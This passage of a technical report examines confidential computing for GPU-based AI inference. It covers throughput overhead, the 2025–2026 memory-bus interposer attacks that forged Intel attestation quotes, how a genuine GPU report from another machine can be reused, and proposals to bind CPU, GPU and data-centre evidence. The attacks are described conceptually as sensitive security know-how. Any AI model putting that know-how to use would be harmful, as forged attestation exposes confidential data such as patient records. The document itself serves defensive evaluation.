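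In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid measured the widest range on a server with Intel TDX and eight B200s. They used the same machine, disks and GPUs for each pair of runs and changed only the confidential-computing settings. Their employer presumably has an interest in showing that confidential computing has acceptable overhead, but they also published the unfavourable results.

| Measured by | GPUs | Model and serving software | Simultaneous requests | Tokens in / out | Throughput lost |
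|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 NVL | Llama 2 7B, vLLM 0.8.5 | Several batch sizes | Several lengths | 4.4–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, SGLang with fixes | 4–256 | 1,024 / 1,024 | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, SGLang with fixes | 4–256 | 8,192 / 1,024 | 1.0–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, SGLang without fixes | 16–64 | Not stated | 34–39% |
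| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, SGLang with fixes | 1–32 | 1,024 / 256 | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, SGLang with fixes | 32 | 1,024 / 2,048 | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, SGLang with fixes | 32 | 1,024 / 256 | 14% |

The large losses on a single GPU come mostly from software. After each step, the CPU copies the new tokens from the GPU. SGLang, a widely used serving program, normally does this while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential computing mode, the copy goes through the bounce buffer and the program has to wait for it, which leaves the GPU idle. In the test with Qwen3-8B and 64 simultaneous requests, GPU utilisation fell from 74 to 57 per cent and output fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second. Moving the copy to a separate CPU thread solves most of the problem. NVIDIA's test included this fix, so its 98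 per cent figure doesn't apply to software without it.

A provider running the unpatched version could get 64 per cent more output from the same GPU by leaving the mode off. This is a strong financial incentive, and a good reason for customers to ask for signed evidence that the mode is on.

### Where the remaining overhead arises

NVIDIA and the independent researchers largely agree that the GPU's calculations run at almost full speed and that the delays come from starting work and moving data.

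Each time the CPU starts a piece of work on the GPU, it sends a protected command. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch with the mode off and 15.7 with it on, a difference of about 12 microseconds. This adds up because generating a single token for each request can take many launches:

extra time per step ≈ number of launches × 12 microseconds

With vLLM and Qwen3.5-9B, a step had about 185 launches, so the formula predicts a delay of about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured step time grew by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Asad and Grunseid treat this as confirmation, but they also derive the 185 figure from the delay, which makes the match weaker evidence for the formula.

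The delay hardly depends on batch size, so it matters less in larger batches, where each step takes longer. This test used a batch of only eight, and throughput fell by a third. Programmers can also reduce the delay by bundling many launches into one with a feature called CUDA graphs. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, the mode made each step 2.41 times as long without bundling and 1.04 times as long with it.

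On several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software can't remove. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 11 to 18 per cent of the bandwidth for direct transfers between GPUs, and small writes took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. They report a loss of 10 per cent for operations that combine data from all the GPUs, but their figures of 185 and 156 gigabytes a second give a loss of 16 per cent. By contrast, a reply in the forum thread about Blackwell said that performance would not degrade because the hardware encrypts at close to full speed.

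The effect on users depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. MiniMax-M2.7 runs across several GPUs, which exchange the most data while they read the prompt. The server lost 14 per cent of its throughput with 256-token answers, but longer answers spread the overhead of reading the prompt over more output. The hospital's request, a letter of about a page and a short summary, resembles the short-answer case. The loss would be much smaller on a model that fits on one GPU, since Qwen2.5-72B lost under 1 per cent with the same prompt and answer lengths. Splitting MiniMax-M2.7 across four GPUs instead of eight also cut the loss for long answers from about 3 to 1.5 per cent and kept 94 per cent of the throughput.

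The same model can give different results in different tests. NVIDIA reported a loss of 1.0 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B with 32 simultaneous requests and prompts of 8,192 tokens. Asad and Grunseid measured 8.3 per cent with the same model and number of requests, and prompts of about the same length. They used B200s instead of B300s, asked for 256 tokens of output instead of 1,024, and had switched off two of SGLang's optimisations to isolate the effect of the fixes. Both figures are valid for their conditions, so a provider who quotes one should state those conditions.

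Training loses more performance than inference because the GPUs exchange data constantly. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of about 10 to 13 per cent on eight B200s, and larger losses with 8-bit arithmetic.

### Costs that throughput figures miss

Loading a model takes longer because its weights have to pass through the encrypted connection. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes a second in different tests, against 51.6 with confidential computing off. At those speeds, a 100-gigabyte model would take 10 to 29 seconds to load instead of 2. They did not measure the time for attestation or for starting the CVM, so a service that often starts new machines needs to measure both itself.

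The mode also reserves about 700 megabytes of a B200's memory, which is minor on a GPU with 183 gigabytes available. Losing the profiling tools, which are available only in devtools mode, is a bigger inconvenience for developers.

Confidential computing mode limits models that need more than one server more severely, because it blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Data has to travel through the CPU instead. Chrapek and colleagues cite a maximum of 3 gigabytes a second between confidential GPU machines, compared with 40 without the protection.

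For small jobs, the cheapest protected option may be a CPU alone. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on Intel CPUs inside a TDX virtual machine and found that a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token at small batch sizes. The two cost about the same at a batch size of 128, and the GPU also became the better choice as prompts grew longer. Intel supported the research and supplied hardware, and the prices came from Google's spot market, where they change often. A hospital with a small model and few requests could use a CPU-only service, which would need a CPU quote and evidence about the software but no GPU report.

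## Forged CPU quotes and reused GPU reports, autumn 2025

Anyone who controls the signing key can forge a CPU quote. CENSUS warned in April 2025 that Intel could do this. By the end of October, researchers had shown that a server's owner could too, with equipment costing less than $1,000.

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, had already shown in 2020 that someone tapping the wires between a CPU and its memory could see which addresses a protected program used and infer what it was doing. But the equipment seemed expensive. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, cites the 2020 paper for a cost of around $170,000. It adds that projects relying on TEEs often admitted the technology's history of flaws but argued that attackers would need a carefully controlled laboratory and costly hardware.

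### Equal data, equal ciphertext

A server's main memory sits on modules that plug into motherboard slots. Someone who taps the connection to a CVM's memory sees only encrypted data (ciphertext).

The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences against physical attacks, explains that the ciphertext depends on the key, the memory address and the data. If the CPU writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. If a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to one address, an observer sees only two ciphertexts, and once they learn what one of them means, they can read every later answer. Software that signs with a secret key is exposed in a similar way, because the values it handles depend on that key.

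The first version of Intel's SGX, made for PCs, resisted this because its encryption changed with every write. It also detected altered or replayed data. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up these protections on servers to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks on servers with DDR4 memory became public on 30 September 2025. Both require physical access to the server to insert an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

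WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses a passive interposer, which only observes. The researchers matched ciphertexts to the data behind them and recovered the key that signs SGX quotes. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the interposer can be built from second-hand electronics for under $1,000. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the attack took less than 45 minutes, and Intel's verification library accepted the forged quotes. The researchers used a forged quote to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain project, and received a secret that the network gives only to attested machines.

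Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an active interposer that makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location. Intel confirms that this gave the researchers read and write access to SGX-protected memory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) describes how SEV-SNP virtual machines could lose both confidentiality and integrity, and assumes an attacker with privileged control of the software and access to the motherboard. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros. The same team published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Battering RAM still worked after Intel and AMD had released software fixes for BadRAM.

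The September results did not break Intel's attestation for GPU servers because they concerned SGX on third-generation Xeon processors. The H100 machines that CENSUS tested had fourth-generation Xeons, which use DDR5 memory and support TDX.

### TEE.fail

On 28 October, the WireTap team published TEE.fail, an attack that works on DDR5 memory. Intel's announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected. The team also attacked AMD's Zen 5 server processors. The attacker needs physical access and control of the host's operating system, which a server's owner already has.

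In their main result, Chuang and colleagues extracted the certification key, which is used to certify the key that signs a processor's quotes, from a fully updated machine. They could then certify signing keys they had created and sign quotes with any content they liked. SGX and TDX both depend on the certification key, so extracting it once undermines both.

According to the essay by Ritual's engineer, the researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still received "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level. A careful forger could instead fill in the expected measurements, as Intel could if it forged a quote, and checking that the processor had its latest updates wouldn't expose the forgery either.

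On AMD, by contrast, Chuang and colleagues used traffic on the memory wires to recover signing keys from OpenSSL, the encryption library, while it ran inside a CVM. Ciphertext hiding, a feature of AMD's newest processors, keeps the hypervisor from seeing a CVM's encrypted memory but can't hide that traffic. Recovering the keys is a serious breach of confidentiality, but the researchers don't report stealing AMD's attestation key in their summary. Press accounts tended to merge the two results.

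| Attack | Memory | Device | Cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Passive | Under $1,000 | Key that signs SGX quotes |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Active | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory; AMD virtual machines also affected |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Passive | Under $1,000 | Intel certification key, covering SGX and TDX; keys of a program in an AMD virtual machine |

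Reported times for the TEE.fail attack range from three to about 15 minutes, possibly because they cover different parts of it. Even 15 minutes would fit into a maintenance visit.

In a separate test, Chuang and colleagues took a Secret Network machine's own key directly from its enclave without attacking Intel's certification key, so better protection for the certification key would not have stopped them. The machine's key gave them the master key shared by all the network's validators, and with it access to the confidential data of every contract.

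### A genuine GPU report from another computer

The researchers then tested two applications on dstack, Phala Network's software for running applications in TDX virtual machines. One hosts notebooks for programmers, and the other provides a chat interface to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

The attack required two separate failures. The first was a forged CPU quote for a protected virtual machine that didn't exist. The second was the reuse of an authentic attestation report, which the researchers took from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented as their own. The report passed NVIDIA's checks, but those checks didn't show that the GPU was in the machine doing the work.

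Nobody reported extracting a GPU's signing key. The key comes from a secret in the GPU's silicon, and an H100's memory is inside the chip package, so there is no slot for this kind of interposer. The GPU's signature remains good evidence about the GPU that made it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a press report that TEE.fail defeats the protections of "all three chipmakers". For NVIDIA, this is true of a service that relies on the combined evidence.

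The second failure depended on the first. With a genuine quote, the hospital could identify the software in the CVM and rely on it to request the report from the GPU it was actually using. A forged quote removes this assurance. The hospital's nonce doesn't help, because the operator can pass it to the distant GPU and get back a fresh report.

If the hospital sent its letter to such a server, the record could look perfect:

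| Field | Source of the value | What it says about the machine that read the letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPU model | Genuine report from another computer | Nothing; the work may have run on a cheaper chip |
| Driver version | Genuine GPU report, plus forged measurements of the virtual machine | Nothing |
| Firmware measurements | Genuine report from another computer | Nothing |
| TEE status | Forged CPU quote and genuine GPU report | False |

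Proof that the GPU was local would correct the first and third rows, but the operator could still read the letter in the CPU's memory before the driver encrypts it for the GPU.

### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD replied that these attacks fall outside what their products promise. Intel cited its 2021 paper, where it had said that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering or replay, when the attacker has physical access. It declined to issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw, and said that relying parties should understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise cited an earlier technical paper and said it planned no mitigations. NVIDIA appears to take a similar position. Chutes, an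 inference network that uses independently owned GPUs, says NVIDIA treats a physical interposer on the GPU's baseboard as out of scope.

The chipmakers are right that their documents exclude physical attacks, and researchers often exclude them too. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting properties of AI models, assumes an attacker who controls the host but does not use memory interposers or physically swap GPUs.

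Chuang and colleagues don't dispute what the documents say, but they object that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. For example, Phala's marketing piece *GPU TEE Deep Dive* describes data as "protected end-to-end" and recommends the technology for sensitive AI in public clouds or shared environments. Schneier, a security writer, goes further and says that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are meant to guard against.

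Rob Stubbs, a reader of his post, disagreed. He thinks the main benefits of TEEs are protection from malicious software on the same machine and evidence about the code. Resisting every physical threat would take the tamper-proofing of hardware security modules, the devices that banks and others use to store keys.

Stubbs describes the engineering accurately, but the hospital can't see these limits in an attestation token. A quote can have the same "UpToDate" status whether it comes from a guarded data centre or from a processor whose owner has stolen its key. Intel's advice to consider physical protection is sound, but an ordinary TDX quote contains nothing that would let a customer follow it.

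### Attacks and hardware in 2026

Replacing deterministic encryption with random encryption would not by itself stop DDRop, an attack that exploits the lack of a freshness check on memory. Researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google used an interposer that discards some of the data on its way to memory, so the processor later reads an old value as if it were current. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the device costs under $200, and the attack requires brief physical access and control of the server's software. On Intel TDX, the researchers gained full control of protected virtual machines and could forge attestation, while the effect on AMD was more limited.

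After the Battering RAM attack, Intel suggested a memory integrity-checking mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 processors, as a partial defence. The mode helps against attacks that redirect addresses but seems less suited to DDRop, because an old value that the processor itself wrote is still authentic.

Other attacks in 2026 needed no physical access at all:

- **Fabricked**, from ETH Zurich, lets a malicious host read and write the memory of AMD CVMs and forge their attestation reports. The host does this through the motherboard firmware. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it worked every time on Zen 5. AMD gave it a CVE and listed firmware updates.
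- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the secret from which AMD's third-generation EPYC processors derive their report-signing keys, using software alone. As its title suggests, a report from such a processor may show current firmware and still be worthless.
- **Mior**, published in November, allows a host that controls the hypervisor and BIOS to alter a virtual machine's memory and fake the signed report about its software. Khandelwal, in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, describes laboratory tests on EPYC processors.

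The last three weaken the argument that AMD's reports held up better than Intel's in 2025. They also involve attackers that confidential computing does claim to stop, and AMD responded to Fabricked with updates.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* provides firmware fixes, dated December 2025, for another physical attack even though the company classes it as outside its threat model. It also lists a platform information bit for the fix, which presumably lets a relying party check for it.

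The memory attacks are harder to fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing CPUs with a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale. According to a press report quoted by another of Schneier's readers, the researchers' stopgap is for software to add a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data before encryption, so that identical data no longer produces identical ciphertext. This doubles the memory the protected data takes up, and developers would have to rewrite their software.

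New processors don't yet offer a clear remedy. In October 2026 Intel announced that it would end SGX after its upcoming Diamond Rapids generation and concentrate on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* lists protected connections to devices, post-quantum cryptography and better attestation as planned additions to TDX, but gives no dates and doesn't mention new memory encryption. AMD has announced chips with a layer of sensors that detect physical tampering. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* says these are specialised chips for uses such as defence and networking, not EPYC server processors, and that samples are due in the second half of 2027.

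### A large cloud, a small host and an anonymous network

The vendors' position is reasonable for customers of hyperscale clouds such as Google's or Microsoft's. The essay from Ritual's engineer describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. Installing an interposer there would involve several people and leave traces. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, formerly of Google, who argues that ordering staff to steal from customers makes no business sense when one whistleblower could destroy the company's reputation.

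The less visible risks are greater here. An insider who controls the firmware needs no interposer, as Fabricked shows. A government could also compel the operator to help. According to the essay, the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which are secret demands for records, in 2023. The essay's suggestion that a government might also obtain processor keys from Intel or AMD is speculative, although CENSUS found that Intel can derive them. A hospital that worries mainly about thieves and dishonest technicians can accept a large cloud's quote if it has good reason to believe that the machine is in that cloud's data center.

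A small GPU host is a harder case because, even if it is honest and guards its building well, its customers have little way of knowing. According to the same essay, a TDX quote from a mid-sized provider such as OVH looks no different from one made in an attacker's garage. The owner may be the technician, so no second employee is likely to notice tampering. The owner can also gain output by turning confidential computing off, and an interposer under $1,000 costs little compared with a GPU server. Attestation still protects against outside intruders and other tenants, but the hospital needs a contract, an inspection or some other reason to trust the owner.

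In an anonymous network, anyone with suitable hardware can join and receive work, so the vendors' assumption that the operator is trustworthy does not hold. The WireTap researchers recommended that networks stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted nodes. According to the essay, every network that published a response either already had other admission controls or added them. Secret Network, for example, now lets machines on Microsoft's Azure join automatically but requires approval for other machines.

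Adding operators can help catch wrong answers, because one honest machine running the same job can reveal an error, but each added machine that holds a secret is another place from which it can leak. A single dishonest recipient could make the hospital's letter public, so a network that chooses the recipient at random is only as private as the least trustworthy machine it might choose.

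## Tying CPU, GPU and location together, 2025 and 2026

A fresh nonce would not have exposed the reused GPU report in the TEE.fail demonstration. Suppose a server's owner advertises an H100 in confidential computing mode. The server has a real Intel CPU with TDX, but the GPU inside it is a cheaper card that can't protect its memory. The owner's only H100 is in another building. The hospital asks for proof:

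1. The hospital sends one nonce and asks for evidence about both the CPU and the GPU.
2. The server produces a CPU quote that contains the nonce.
3. The owner forwards the nonce to the other building, where the H100 signs a report that contains it too.
4. The server returns the quote and the report together.

Both signatures are valid, both nonces are correct, and nobody has revoked any of the certificates. If the hospital checks nothing else, it sends its letter, and the cheaper card processes the letter in memory that the owner can read.

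A time limit hardly helps, because forwarding 32 bytes takes milliseconds. Chaining the nonces doesn't help either, because a nonce is evidence of when a device signed, not of which other device is in the same machine. If the hospital required the GPU's nonce to be a hash of the CPU quote, the report would show that the GPU signed after the quote existed, but the owner could forward the hash as easily as the first nonce.

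### The measured virtual machine as the link

The CPU and GPU need to share something that the owner can't forward, and the encrypted session between them can serve this purpose. In Graviton, the 2018 research design, a single GPU signature covered both the firmware version and the session key. On NVIDIA's current GPUs, software inside the CVM makes the connection. Intel says the CPU's TEE establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data flowing to it.

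Suppose the hospital has confirmed that the CVM's measurements match known software. That software includes the genuine kernel driver, which opens an SPDM session with whatever GPU the host has attached. The GPU signs its part of the key exchange, which lets the driver identify it. The software then generates a nonce, uses it to request a report from that GPU, checks the certificates and measurements, and marks the GPU as ready only if they pass.

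If the owner forwards this traffic to the H100 in the other building, the H100 has to do the work itself, because it holds the session keys and the cheaper card can't decrypt the letter. The owner can still choose which GPU to use, but can no longer present one GPU's report while using another.

The hospital also needs a connection to that particular CVM. A TDX quote has a 64-byte field called report data, which software in the CVM can fill with a nonce, a public key or a hash. The software can generate a key pair and put a hash of the public key and the hospital's nonce in this field. The hospital can then encrypt its letter to that key, and only software in that CVM can decrypt it.

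All of this depends on the CPU quote being genuine and on what the measured software does. If the owner can forge a quote, the software it describes may not exist. A start-up script that marks the GPU as ready after a failed check would still have valid measurements, and only someone who had read the script would know about the flaw.

### Two results in one token

Composite attestation in Intel Trust Authority puts the CPU and GPU results into one token, and Intel prefers it to attesting the GPU alone. Client software collects a quote from the CVM and evidence from the GPU driver, then sends both to Trust Authority. Trust Authority checks the quote but forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote service, which returns its own signed token. Trust Authority then checks that token's certificate and copies the result into an "nvgpu" section, next to a "tdx" section for the CPU. One request can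 cover up to eight GPUs.

According to Intel, the two verifiers check the two pieces of evidence separately. Intel calls the evidence independent and allows the GPU server to be "local or remote", provided that the GPU's driver runs on the same server as the GPU. Intel's signature on the combined token therefore shows that both pieces of evidence arrived in one request, which the owner in the example could have sent.

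Intel's C client returns an error if any GPU in the system has an unsupported architecture, so it would reject the server with the cheaper card. But the client runs on the server, and the owner could replace it. A relying party gets this protection only if the CVM's measurements cover the client. A sound policy for a composite token therefore has to require specific CVM measurement values, as well as success in both sections.

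### The draft from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA

Engineers from the three companies have proposed a token with an explicit claim about binding. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format for verifiers to report on confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The newest revision, dated 19 July 2026, is an individual Internet-Draft that the IETF has not adopted, and it expires in January 2027 unless renewed.

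The token has one part for the CPU platform, one for the virtual machine and one for each GPU. Each part has its own status and keeps values copied from the device's signed evidence separate from the verifier's conclusions. The two are hard to tell apart in many current records.

Kostal and colleagues apply what they call an "all-or-nothing" rule. A relying party should release secrets only when the verifier has established that every component is trusted and bound to the others. If one GPU in a server of eight fails this check, the relying party should withhold the secrets.

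The binding claim, ear_all_submods_bound, can be "true", "false" or "unknown". Kostal and colleagues define "true" as meaning that the components are provably bound to each other, but they don't specify what a verifier must check before writing it, so two verifiers could use it for different levels of proof. The value is a text string, and in languages such as Python and JavaScript any non-empty string counts as true, including "false". A carelessly written policy could therefore accept a token that reports no binding. A policy should compare the exact text and, because the claim is optional, reject a token without it.

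Another claim gives the purpose of the GPU's evidence. A GPU can answer attestation requests from the data centre's management system as well as from a CVM. Without a purpose claim, an operator might reuse a result from a routine hardware check as evidence of confidential computing. The sample token in the draft has the purpose "CC-Bounce-Buffer", named after the buffer that confidential computing mode uses today. NVIDIA's version 3.0 token has no claim for the confidential computing mode, so the purpose claim seems to fill part of that gap.

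Two assumptions limit where the format applies. First, the set of GPUs must stay fixed after deployment. The token describes the machine only at the moment the evidence was collected, so the platform must block anyone from adding a GPU later, and any change requires a new attestation. Second, each GPU must not share its secrets with other GPUs over NVLink. A large model split across eight GPUs constantly shares data over NVLink, so it falls outside this trust model even on Blackwell, where the hardware encrypts that traffic. A hospital that uses such a model should not rely on this token alone to cover the links between GPUs.

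### Reading the sample token

The July revision includes a complete sample token. Its overall status is "affirming", the format's positive result, and its binding claim is "true", but the details inside the token are less reassuring.

| Part of the token | Status | Details in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| CPU platform | affirming | Platform status "OutOfDate", with two Intel security advisories |
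| Virtual machine | affirming | Secure Boot on, but code-signing enforcement marked as disabled |
| GPU | affirming | Two components match reference values; two have no reference value |
| Whole token | affirming | Binding "true" |

The CPU platform's status date is 14 May 2025, and the token became valid more than six months later, on 2 December 2025. Accepting such a platform temporarily can be reasonable, because firmware updates interrupt service. Here the decision came from a policy named "tdx-default-v1", and a relying party that reads only the status would not know that.

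On the GPU, the hardware configuration and one security processor match their reference values. The verifier found no reference value for the fuses or one group of firmware. Kostal and colleagues call these components unmatched, as distinct from mismatched components, whose values differ from the reference. No components are listed as mismatched, so the verifier found nothing known to be wrong. The missing reference values matter particularly for the fuses, which NVIDIA's 2023 slides describe as holding the settings for debugging, firmware revocation and confidential computing.

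In the virtual machine's part, the claim tpm_signingdisabled is true. The draft defines this to mean that the system allows unsigned binaries to load. If that were accurate, Secure Boot would be weak evidence about the kernel driver. But the value may mean little there, because the sample machine runs Debian Linux and several neighbouring claims concern Windows features.

The GPU's reported model is also inconsistent. Its hwmodel claim, "R0gxMDA=", decodes to GH100, the Hopper chip, but all four components in the comparison have names beginning with GB100, the Blackwell chip. A billing check that read only hwmodel would record the wrong generation.

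The nonces don't match either. The token's nonce is 16 bytes long and the GPU's is 48, although NVIDIA's current software requires 32. A SHA-384 hash is also 48 bytes long, so the CVM could have derived the GPU's nonce from other evidence, but the draft doesn't explain the difference. Even a derived nonce would be open to forwarding, so it couldn't justify the "true" in the binding claim.

The sample is evidently a composite of several records. Its issue time is in October 2022, three years before its validity period starts, and one field contains a placeholder. It therefore doesn't show that Microsoft's or NVIDIA's verifier would approve this machine. However, the format allows such a result, and developers often build their first policy from a published example.

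A relying party can avoid these problems by checking the details as well as the status:

- The CPU platform's status is "UpToDate", or an older status that the relying party accepts until a date it has chosen.
- The lists of unmatched and mismatched GPU components are both empty.
- The GPU model agrees with the names of the measured components.
- Debugging is off, and the virtual machine doesn't allow unsigned code.
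- The purpose is the expected one, and the relying party can trace each nonce to the one it sent.

Such a policy also has to specify the revision it was written for. The May revision by Kostal and colleagues used the prefix "azurevm_" for many claims about the virtual machine, and the July revision changed it to "tpm_". A policy written for the May revision would check for claims that no longer exist, and if it accepted missing claims, it would skip those checks without warning.

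### One signature for a whole server

*An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026) proposes a way to combine the evidence that a verifier's token depends on. The draft, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, is dated 1 September 2026 and is also an individual submission. At present, checking a whole server means sending a separate request to every device and working out from the answers how the devices fit together.

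In this design, one trusted component, such as the server's root-of-trust chip, acts as the lead attester. It signs a token that contains the verifier's nonce, its own measurements and a SHA-384 hash of the evidence from each device. The full evidence is sent with the token and keeps the devices' original signatures. The verifier recomputes every hash, checks every device's signature and confirms that all the devices signed the same nonce.

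The software that collects the evidence doesn't have to be trustworthy. It can't forge a signature, but it can omit a device, mislabel it, or fetch evidence from somewhere else. In the hospital's example, the owner forwards the nonce to the distant H100 and passes the H100's report to the lead attester, which signs the hash.

The verifier can catch this substitution only if it has a trusted list of the devices that belong in that server and the list names a different GPU for that position. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their format can't detect the substitution without such a list. They also state that the format doesn't prove which physical connector a device uses or prevent someone from relaying traffic on the bus.

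The draft leaves some practical questions about the list to other documents, such as who signs it and how quickly it changes after a technician replaces a GPU. The list also suits the operator better than the hospital, because Sun and colleagues wrote the format for checking platforms and exclude attestation by tenants from its scope.

### Trusted device assignment

Hardware can do some of the work that the kernel driver now does in software. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a standard from the group that maintains PCIe, lets a CVM accept a device into its protected area. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) explains that a device must supply evidence of its identity, firmware and configuration before a virtual machine can trust it.

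Trusted firmware on the CPU opens an SPDM session with the device and sets up encryption on the PCIe link. It then locks the device's configuration so that the host can't change it unnoticed. The CVM examines the device's evidence and the locked configuration, and decides whether to accept the device. If it does, the device can read and write the CVM's private memory directly. If the host changes the locked configuration, the device leaves its running state and loses that access.

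Intel's implementation is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. For inference, the most visible change would be the removal of the bounce buffer. For attestation, the connection would depend on the CPU's firmware and the locked device as well as the driver. The CVM would still have to pass this information to the outside, and Poirier and colleagues propose a standard format for this. Sun and colleagues' token can include evidence in that format.

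Public evidence suggests that GPU services don't yet routinely use protected device connections. NVIDIA's GPUs relied on bounce buffers with driver 590, and TDX support for protected device connections was still planned in October 2026. The purpose claim in the draft from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA already allows for "CC-TDISP", so a future token could show which method a GPU was using. That would be better evidence than a product sheet, because the feature needs support from the CPU, GPU, hypervisor and guest operating system.

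TDISP doesn't establish where the hardware is. Someone relaying the encrypted link couldn't read it, and the CVM would still be connected to the GPU it accepted, but that GPU could be in a different room from the one the customer expects.

### Binding a virtual machine to a data centre

Location matters because the memory attacks of 2025 need access to the motherboard. An ordinary TDX quote doesn't show where the machine is. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes the firmware for its confidential VMs, so anyone can run it on their own server and get a quote that looks like one from Google's data centre.

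The keys in Azure's virtual TPM have certificates that chain to Microsoft, which the essay treats as Microsoft's statement that the machine is in Azure. Google also signs certificates for its virtual TPMs, according to Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach's *Mind the Gap*, but nothing on Google's cloud connected those certificates to the TDX quote.

In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), from the Technical University of Munich and the blockchain company Flashbots, built a design called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It combines the CPU maker's signature with evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified.

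Simply combining the evidence would allow another version of the forwarded-nonce attack. An attacker could run the CVM on a server at home and forward its TPM requests to an honest machine in the cloud. Both pieces of evidence would be genuine, but, as Flashbots explains, the TPM evidence would come from the cloud and the CVM evidence from a machine the attacker physically controls. Rezabek and colleagues call this a "mix-and-match" attack.

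DCEA's strictest version is for rented bare-metal servers, where the customer installs the hypervisor and an outsider has no reason to trust it:

1. Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM software at launch, and records the results in two registers of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold the approved values.
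3. The physical TPM, which the cloud provider has certified, signs a statement about that key.
4. The CVM puts a hash of the public key in its TDX quote.
5. The verifier checks both chains of certificates, and compares the virtual TPM's record of the boot with the runtime registers in the quote.

The last comparison can't identify a machine, because two servers with the same software have identical values. Rezabek and colleagues note this and rely on the certificates for identity. The hash in step 4 exposes a quote signed with another machine's key. By itself, it wouldn't expose an attacker who forwarded every TPM request consistently, since the CVM would then receive the distant machine's key and put that key's hash in the quote. The second step seems to be the defence against this attack. The distant key works only under host software that the verifier has approved, and approved software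 should not answer requests on behalf of a virtual machine on another server.

For ordinary cloud VMs, the provider runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, so customers must trust the provider to operate them honestly. Rezabek and colleagues accept this weaker guarantee and argue that a provider would lose more by attacking its own customers than it could gain.

They tested the speed of each step with 500 repetitions:

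| Step | Google's confidential VM | Bare metal |
|---|---|---|
| TPM quote | 0.3 s (virtual TPM) | 0.55 s (physical TPM) |
| TDX attestation | 0.05 s | 1.1 s |
| Comparing the records | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Sum | About 0.55 s | About 1.85 s |

Rezabek and colleagues give a total of about 0.6 seconds, which fits the first column. The total for bare metal, which has the stronger guarantee, is about three times as long. Either time is acceptable for a check at the start of a session, and the two attestations can run in parallel. These tests measured only speed. The evidence that the design resists relays is a formal proof, which assumes an attacker who controls the software but can't touch the hardware.

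DCEA also depends on what each provider offers. Of the five providers Rezabek and colleagues surveyed, only Google supported both versions on TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the runtime registers the comparison needs. On Azure, the virtual TPM and the TDX quote cover different software, so their values can't be matched directly.

A virtual TPM's certificates often include the cloud region and availability zone, which a model company might want to keep private. Rezabek and colleagues suggest comparing the records inside the CVM and releasing only a yes or no. But for a hospital whose patient data must stay in one country, the location may be the most useful part of the evidence. Under this approach, the hospital would have to trust the software's answer and would not see the region.

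### Intel's ownership endorsements

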